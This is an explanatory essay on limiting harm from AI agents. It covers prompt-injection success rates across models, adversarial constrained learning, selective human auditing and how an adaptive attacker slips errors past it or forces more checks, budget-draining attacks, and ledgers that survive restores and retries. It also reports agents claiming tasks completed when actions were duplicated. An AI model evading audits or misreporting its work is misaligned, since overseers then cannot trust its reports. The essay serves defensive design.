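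The success rate for one attempt doesn't predict the rate for 200. Multiplying 17.8% by 200 gives 3,560%, which is not a probability. If the attempts were independent, the rate would reach the observed 78.6% after about eight attempts and practically 100% after 200 (1 − (1 − 0.178)^200). One likely reason it doesn't is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so a scenario that has withstood ten attempts will probably withstand the eleventh.

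The formula can also underestimate the risk, as it did when exactly one of 1,000 actions was bound to fail. If exactly one of 100 phrasings works, an attacker who never repeats a phrasing is certain to succeed within 100 attempts, but the formula gives 63%. An allowance for prompt injection therefore has to come from tests in which an attacker who learns from failures makes at least as many attempts as a real attacker could.

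Later models resist these attacks much better. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, in The Decoder, reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic's June 2026 system card listed the Mythos 5 result as the best to date.

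These figures also leave the risk from a persistent attacker uncertain. An attacker making 200 attempts would succeed about 24% of the time if the 15 attempts on Opus 5 were independent, but the rate might stay at 2% if all the successes came from a few weak scenarios. The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran with two protective layers, one that scans incoming data and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the success rate was 3.7%. By the rule for clean trials, this result supports an upper limit of 2.3% on the success rate with both layers, provided that the scenarios resemble the attacks the agent will face.

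A certificate like Baheri and Wei's doesn't need these rates, because it already assumes the worst choice of permitted actions.

### Limits chosen by an opponent

Learning theorists study a harder case, in which the opponent also decides how much each action counts against a limit. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009), a learner and an opponent choose at the same time, and their choices together determine a reward and a penalty. The average penalty must not exceed zero in the long run. The benchmark is the best average reward that a fixed mix of actions could have earned against the opponent's actual choices while keeping the average penalty within that limit.

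Mannor and colleagues use a small game to prove that no learner can always match this benchmark. The action and condition names below are only illustrative.

| | Quiet conditions | Hostile conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Cautious action | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

If at most half the steps are hostile, a learner that is always bold stays within the limit and earns 1 per step. But the learner doesn't know how many hostile steps are coming. The opponent keeps conditions hostile until the learner has been cautious on at least a quarter of all steps so far. The learner has to reach that point, because if the hostile conditions never ended, it could be bold at most half the time. The opponent then makes conditions quiet for as many steps as the hostile stretch lasted, and repeats the cycle.

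At the end of each cycle, half of all steps have been hostile, so the benchmark is 1. But the learner has been cautious on at least one step in eight, so it has earned at most 7/8 per step. It can guarantee only 1/2 when half the steps are hostile, which is midway between the 1 it could earn if every step were quiet and the 0 it could earn if every step were hostile. For a single limit, Mannor and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee of this kind is possible.

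*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) avoids the impossibility by using an easier benchmark, which must keep to the budget over every window of K steps. This excludes policies that exceed the budget for a long time and make up for it later.

The penalties in the game can also cancel out. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) distinguishes net violation, which allows this offsetting, from hard violation, which counts only the breaches. If an agent exceeds its limit by 1 euro on each of 1,000 steps and then stays 1 euro below it for another 1,000, its net violation is zero and its hard violation is 1,000 euros. Hard violation never decreases, so it matches total harm more closely.

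### Potentials for total violation

Algorithms that bound hard violation use a weaker benchmark, the best single action that stays within the limit at every step. They assume that such an action exists and that the limits and losses are convex. Convexity roughly means that a compromise between two permitted actions is also permitted, and that its loss is no greater than the weighted average of their losses.

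Sinha and Vaze published a widely used method in 2024. Let Q_t be the total violation after t steps, and let the potential be

Φ(Q) = e^(λQ) − 1.

At each step, the algorithm takes the ordinary loss and adds the new violation multiplied by the slope of the potential, λe^(λQ_t). It then adjusts its next action slightly in the direction that would have lowered this combined loss. The slope grows as violations accumulate, so a further violation of the same size adds more to the loss.

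The proof uses a telescoping sum. Because the potential is convex, it rises at each step by no more than the violation term in the combined loss. The benchmark action never violates a limit, so

regret + Φ(Q_T) ≤ regret on the combined loss ≤ C√T · (1 + λe^(λQ_T)),

where C is a constant. If λ is 1/(2C√T), the last term is only half of e^(λQ_T), so the potential on the left would outgrow the right side if Q_T became too large. This limits Q_T to roughly √T log T. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) lets λ shrink as the run goes on, so nobody has to choose T in advance.

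After each step, a newer algorithm makes a small adjustment to lower the loss and then moves to the nearest action that satisfies every limit so far. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) analyses the case where two numbers describe an action, so the permitted actions form a flat shape. Each new limit may cut off a piece of this shape. A wide cut removes a lot of area, and a narrow cut removes a lot of perimeter. Area and perimeter both start out finite and can only shrink, so the proof combines them as potentials to bound the total violation by a multiple of T^(1/3).

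Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze conjectured that the algorithm's total violation has a fixed ceiling in two dimensions, but their later paper, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026), contradicts this. In it, they construct cases in which violation grows at least as fast as T^((d−1)/(2d)), where d is the number of dimensions. That is T^(1/4) for two dimensions and T^0.45 for ten. Sarkar and Sinha (2026) showed that violation grows no faster than √T in any dimension.

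| Result | Benchmark | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mannor and colleagues | Best fixed mix that meets the limit on average | Impossible in general; a lower reward is achievable |
| Sinha and Vaze | Best single action that meets every limit | Violation of order √T log T |
| Newer algorithm, one dimension | Same | Violation has a fixed ceiling |
| Newer algorithm, two dimensions | Same | Violation between orders T^(1/4) and T^(1/3) in the worst case |
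| Newer algorithm, any dimension | Same | Violation of order at most √T |

As with regret, a bound that grows like √T sets no fixed ceiling. Suppose the bound after T actions is 2√T euros and a firm can survive a loss of 20,000 euros. The bound reaches that figure after 100 million actions, which a fleet of 1,000 agents, each taking 10,000 actions a day, would complete in ten days. Because the opponent reveals each limit only after the agent has acted, even the first violation could be catastrophic.

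An opponent can also make the benchmark worthless by making every useful action violate a limit at least once. Halting may then be the only action that satisfies all the limits, in which case the algorithm guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as one that does nothing.

### Audits against an adaptive opponent

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, apply this theory to human checks of AI decisions. Each decision comes with a confidence score. A person either checks the decision and corrects any error, or lets it through. The aim is to miss at most a fraction α of the errors.

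Their simplest method checks every decision with a score below a threshold and a random fraction γ of the rest. If a random check finds an error, the threshold rises. If a check below the threshold finds one, the threshold falls slightly. The expected number of missed errors, as a fraction of the expected number n of all errors, then differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/n,

where η sets the size of the adjustments. This holds even if an opponent chooses each decision and score after seeing the earlier checks. With α = 5%, γ = 10%, η = 0.1 and 10,000 errors, the difference is at most 0.2 percentage points, so people miss about 500 errors. An attacker who causes ten times as many errors gets about 5,000 past them.

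An attacker can also make people check more decisions. Gibbs and colleagues prove that, against a worst-case attacker, the share of decisions that can go unchecked is at most α + (1 − α)s, where s is the share of decisions that score higher than every error. If even one error gets the highest possible score, this limit falls to α, so people may have to check 95% of decisions when α is 5%. The method saved far more work in tests on ordinary, non-adversarial data.

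### Repairs

The most direct fix is to charge each action for its worst case. In the record example, a change to bank details then counts as 4,001 euros and an ordinary change still counts as 5. A budget of 20,000 euros covers four changes to bank details or 4,000 ordinary ones. As long as the worst-case figures are right, no choice of inputs can push the total harm over the budget. But a firm whose customers often change banks will have to refuse legitimate requests or raise the budget.

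A less demanding defense is to choose at random which actions to check. An attacker who notices that a reviewer checks every tenth action can avoid every check. If the reviewer instead checks each action with an independent probability of 10%, the attacker cannot predict which ones will be checked, and the chance that 30 harmful actions all escape is about 4%. The reviewer has to make a new random choice for each action, because an adaptive attacker can learn a secret schedule that stays the same. Random checks do not help enforce a path limit, because the first harmful action still has a 90% chance of getting through.

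A system can also make whoever sends a request spend a resource, such as computing time. In the hash-table defence by Chakraborty and colleagues, finding an item takes as many units of the resource as the item's position in its list, and each item moves to the front when somebody requests it. An attacker who wants to push another user's item back 100 places from the front has to request 100 items from behind it, which takes at least 5,150 units in total. The user then spends 101 units to find the item.

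The proof is amortised and holds against an adversary who sees everything. It gives each honest user's item an imaginary wallet that always contains enough to pay for the next search. The total put into the wallets grows with the square root of the attacker's spending, so spending 100 times as much raises this part of the honest users' costs about tenfold. This growth rate makes attacks expensive but does not cap the damage a rich attacker can do.

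Charging requesters works less well for agents that read the open web. Someone who writes a hostile web page never sends a request, so the charge falls on the customer whose task led the agent to the page.

### Draining a budget

A hard cap holds whatever inputs the attacker chooses, but the attacker can use up the budget and stop the agent's useful work. Zhou and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost of their attack but seldom stopped it, because attacked runs tended to use as much as the caps allowed.

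The defence by Chen and colleagues allows for this. Each run has a fixed total of tokens, and each part of the task gets its own budget only once. Retrying, restarting or renaming a part doesn't renew its budget. A share of the total goes into a recovery pool that only interrupted parts can use. The pool never refills, because otherwise an attacker could cause interruptions to get more tokens.

In tests with Alibaba's Qwen model under normal conditions, the agent completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task with or without the defence. When tool replies were oversized, it used 201,000 to 219,000 tokens with the defence and up to 913,000 without it. Success rates differed by at most 6 percentage points.

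The objection proved correct when hostile text accumulated in the agent's context. In the heaviest version of this attack, the defence cut token use from 275,000 to 213,000, but the agent completed only 43% of tasks, compared with 57% without the defence. The recovery pool raised the average success rate across all strengths of each attack from 21–31% to 55–64%, and the agents used less than 40% of the pool.

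A system that cannot tell hostile requests from honest ones cannot avoid losing some useful work. Suppose each request may do 10 euros of harm and the limit is 1,000 euros. Once 100 requests have each done that much harm, any system that guarantees the limit must refuse the next one, even if it comes from an honest customer.

An owner can still limit how much work one attacker can stop. If 100 customers share a budget of 10,000 euros, one hostile customer can use it all and leave nothing for the other 99. If each has a separate budget of 100 euros, the attacker can drain only their own. But an honest customer who needs 300 euros then gets only 100, even if the others use nothing. An attacker with 60 accounts could still drain 60% of the total, so opening an account has to require payment or proof of identity.

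The reserve for undoing or finishing work in progress also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Otherwise, an attacker could drain the budget and leave a server half upgraded.

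## Copies, restores and parallel runs that spend the same credit twice

An agent can also exceed its harm budget without any hostile input if it can spend the same credit twice. The amortised bound assumes a single history, in which each state leads to only one next state. Software agents often break this assumption because their owners save and restore them, run several copies at once, and let them repeat requests that seem to have failed.

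### Savings that several futures share

Okasaki (1998), in *Amortization and Persistence via Lazy Evaluation*, studied this problem for data structures whose old versions remain usable, like the binary counter discussed earlier. A program that can return to an old version may spend the same credit again in each sequence of operations it runs from that version.

Another standard example is a queue, from which a program removes items in the order it added them. *Reconciling amortization and persistence* (Leroy, 2023) builds one from two lists. The program adds new items to the rear list and removes them from the front list. When the front list is empty, the program reverses the rear list, at one step per item, and uses it as the new front list. Adding an item takes one step, and the program stores one more credit to cover that item's share of the reversal.

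Suppose a queue's front list holds one item and its rear list ten, with ten stored credits. Removing the front item triggers a ten-step reversal, which the credits cover. If the program returns to the version before the removal and removes the item again, it repeats the reversal. Ten removals from that version take 100 steps for reversals alone, and the stored credits cover only ten of them. The amortised bound for building the queue and removing an item ten times is 32 steps, but the program takes 121.

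The sum no longer telescopes, because the old version's potential of 10 is added once and subtracted ten times.

### Debts that are safe to copy

Okasaki solved this by replacing savings with debts. The program prepares the reversal as soon as the rear list is longer than the front list, but does not run it yet. This postponed computation, called a thunk, runs at most once and then keeps its result for later use. The analysis gives the thunk a debt equal to the time it takes to run, and later operations each reduce that debt by a small amount. The program may use the result only after the debt reaches zero.

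Suppose the program creates a thunk to reverse 11 items when the front list holds ten. It needs the result only after removing those ten, and by then the removals have discharged the debt at one or two steps each. If the program then copies the queue ten times, the reversal still runs only once because all the copies share the thunk. Returning to a version from before the thunk existed leads the program to create a second one, but it must also remove the ten items again, which discharges the second reversal's debt.

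Copying a credit makes the estimate too low, whereas copying a debt can only make it too high. For example, if a ten-step computation has 4 steps of debt left and two copies each count those 4, the total comes to 14 steps instead of 10.

*Thunks and Debits in Separation Logic with Time Credits* (Pottier, Guéneau and colleagues, 2024) proves Okasaki's rules in the proof assistant Coq and uses them to verify three of his data structures. Its rules forbid two parallel threads from trying to run the same thunk at once, because both might do the work, or one might have to wait for the other, and the researchers had no way to bound the extra time.

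Anton Lorenzen's *Persistent Amortised Analysis, Operationally* proves that credits can be used safely with old versions, contrary to what many computer scientists concluded from Okasaki's work. This is safe as long as the program stores credits only on thunks that have not run yet. A thunk runs only once, however many versions share it, so its credits are spent only once. The program must not move credits from one thunk to another, because an old version might still rely on them. Credits added to a thunk that has already run are wasted, which makes the bound looser but not wrong.

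Lorenzen's proofs require a thunk to give the same result whenever it runs. He notes that almost all of the proofs fail if thunks can read data that other parts of the program change. An agent's actions constantly depend on such data and also change it.

### Restoring the agent but not the world

These theorems are about running time, but the same reasoning can apply to harm. Suppose an agent keeps a harm budget of 100 euros in its own memory. Its owner saves the agent, including this balance, and starts ten runs from the saved state. Restoring the agent restores its balance but doesn't undo any harm, so each run may do 100 euros of harm. The total can reach 1,000 euros, whether the runs happen one after another or in parallel.

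In amortised terms, a restore is an action the proof left out. It does no harm itself, but it raises the potential by the amount the agent has spent since the save, up to 100 euros. The limit on total harm after R restores is therefore 100 + 100R euros. Copying a probability budget causes the same problem. If ten copies each have a budget of 1%, the total risk of catastrophe can reach 10%.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate emails and repeated charges to customers. None of the frameworks ensured that each action took effect exactly once. The researchers also tested an agent that made transfers through a simulated bank. The agent repeated a transfer in all ten trials in which they restored it to a point just before the transfer, and in none of the ten trials without a restore.

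The bank did check for duplicates, using a reference number sent with each request. This works for ordinary programs, which send an identical request when they retry. But a language model writes the request anew after a restore and may choose a different number, in which case the bank treats it as a new transfer. A restored agent may also regain a single-use approval that it has already used, and *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how one approval can then lead to two payments. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

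One paper proposes recording every irreversible action outside the agent. If a restored agent requests the same action again, the system returns the recorded result instead of repeating the action. The paper does not test this system, which relies on a language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing.

### Retries that repeat an action

Retries can repeat an action even if nobody restores the agent. When a request times out, the agent can't tell whether it failed, succeeded without a reply, or is still in progress. Khan sorted 110 reports about agents' budgets by cause, and retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports from 12 frameworks. However, two people who independently sorted the reports agreed only moderately on the causes.

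Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 trials in which agents used simulated services, such as billing and email, that failed in various ways. The instructions required every action to happen exactly once. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of trials, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later, they repeated it in 56% of trials. When the network delivered a request twice, the agents saw no error and so had no reason to check, and the action happened twice in 74% of trials.

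Li proves that checking cannot always prevent duplicates. Suppose an agent is guaranteed to finish a task within ten minutes, even if its first request is lost. If that request is lost, the agent must send a second one before the ten minutes are up. If the first request is only slow and takes effect after 11 minutes, every check before then gives the same result as if it had been lost, so the agent sends the second request and the action happens twice.

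Waiting longer before checking works if the service has a known maximum delay. In tests with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that waited up to an hour still duplicated the action in 16% of trials. Having no way to check was sometimes safer than having an unreliable one, because agents that could not check usually asked a human instead. They duplicated the action in 13% of trials when they could not check it, compared with about 30% when they could.

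A more reliable solution is an idempotency key, which is a label attached to a request. The service carries out at most one request per label and returns the original result if it receives the same label again. A thunk handles a computation in the same way. The table shows how often actions were duplicated with four models, one weaker than the others. In the original setup, only a few services accepted keys.

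| What happened to the request | Duplicates, original setup | Duplicates, keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| Succeeded, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Only half of a batch succeeded | 25% | 0% |
| Succeeded after a delay | 61% | 9% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. The 432 retries of delayed requests that used the original key produced no duplicates.

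Models don't always choose the right key when retrying a request. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, showed models a valid key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other models always chose the valid key. It is therefore safer for software outside the model to create the key, store it where a restore cannot erase it, and attach it to every retry.

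The agent's own report is not a reliable record of harm either. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, Li's agents reported that they had completed the task.

### What a sound ledger needs

The ledger has to store the balance where restoring the agent can't change it. A restored agent then gets the current balance, so ten runs from one saved state share 100 euros. The ledger must also check the balance and deduct the charge in a single step, as it must for agents that share a budget.

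A single step is not enough if the network splits and each part has its own copy of the balance. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which both copies show one unit left, and agents in both parts spend it. When the network recovers, the merged record shows a balance of zero, which looks correct even though the agents have spent two units. Zhu and Wang prove that an unassigned unit cannot safely remain available to both parts. The owner has to assign it to one part before the split or stop both from spending it until they reconnect. As with separate budgets for customers, assigning shares in advance can leave money unused.

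When an agent gives part of its budget to another agent, the ledger must subtract that part from the giver's balance. Khan's software enforces this through the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that reuses a budget after giving it away. The amount given must also not be negative. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, allowed negative amounts, so an agent with 100 euros could give a helper −50 euros and have 150 left to spend, although the two balances still added up to 100. The developers have fixed this.

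Shares can also be counted twice when agents combine their work. If two agents each pass on a reference to the same 50 euros, the agent that receives both has 50 euros, not 100. The ledger therefore has to record where each share came from, as well as its size.

A retry needs a new charge unless the first attempt definitely had no effect and can't have one later. Zhu and Wang illustrate this with two agents that may each make one payment. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends one too, but the reply is lost, so the system assumes the payment failed and returns the allowance. The second agent uses this allowance for another payment, and then the first agent's payment goes through. The agents have made three payments on a budget for two. After a timeout, the ledger therefore has to keep the charge unless the service confirms that the request had no effect and blocks it from taking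 effect later.

For example, if an agent attempts a 40-euro refund four times without a key and every attempt times out, the ledger has to reserve 160 euros. If all four attempts use the same key, 40 euros is enough, provided the key is still valid at each retry (services may delete old keys). The ledger also has to record every attempt, including those that software makes without notifying the agent. Li tested a common type of automatic retry and found that it reduced the share of trials in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

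Keys don't replace the ledger, because two requests with different keys can still spend the same money. Refunding a duplicate payment doesn't restore the guarantee either. The refund may fail or cost money, and until it arrives, the total is over the limit.

An agent that seems to have crashed may still be running, so the ledger must ensure that the old agent can no longer spend its share before giving that share to a replacement. In Zhu and Wang's design, each share has a version number that increases when the ledger reissues it, and the service rejects new requests with an old number. Requests the service accepted before the change may still take effect, so their charges remain.

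Zhu and Wang prove that their design keeps total spending within the budget despite crashes, lost messages and repeated requests. They assume that agents cannot bypass the ledger, that the service enforces the maximum charge for each action, and that completed ledger entries survive a crash. The design can leave money reserved forever if nobody can find out whether an action took effect.

Restoring the ledger itself from a backup would break the last of these assumptions. Suppose the balance was 100 euros at midnight and the agents have spent 80 since then. Restoring the midnight backup would let them spend another 100, for a total of 180. The owner should therefore keep the budget frozen after the restore until they have confirmed from the services' own records what the agents have spent and which requests are still open.
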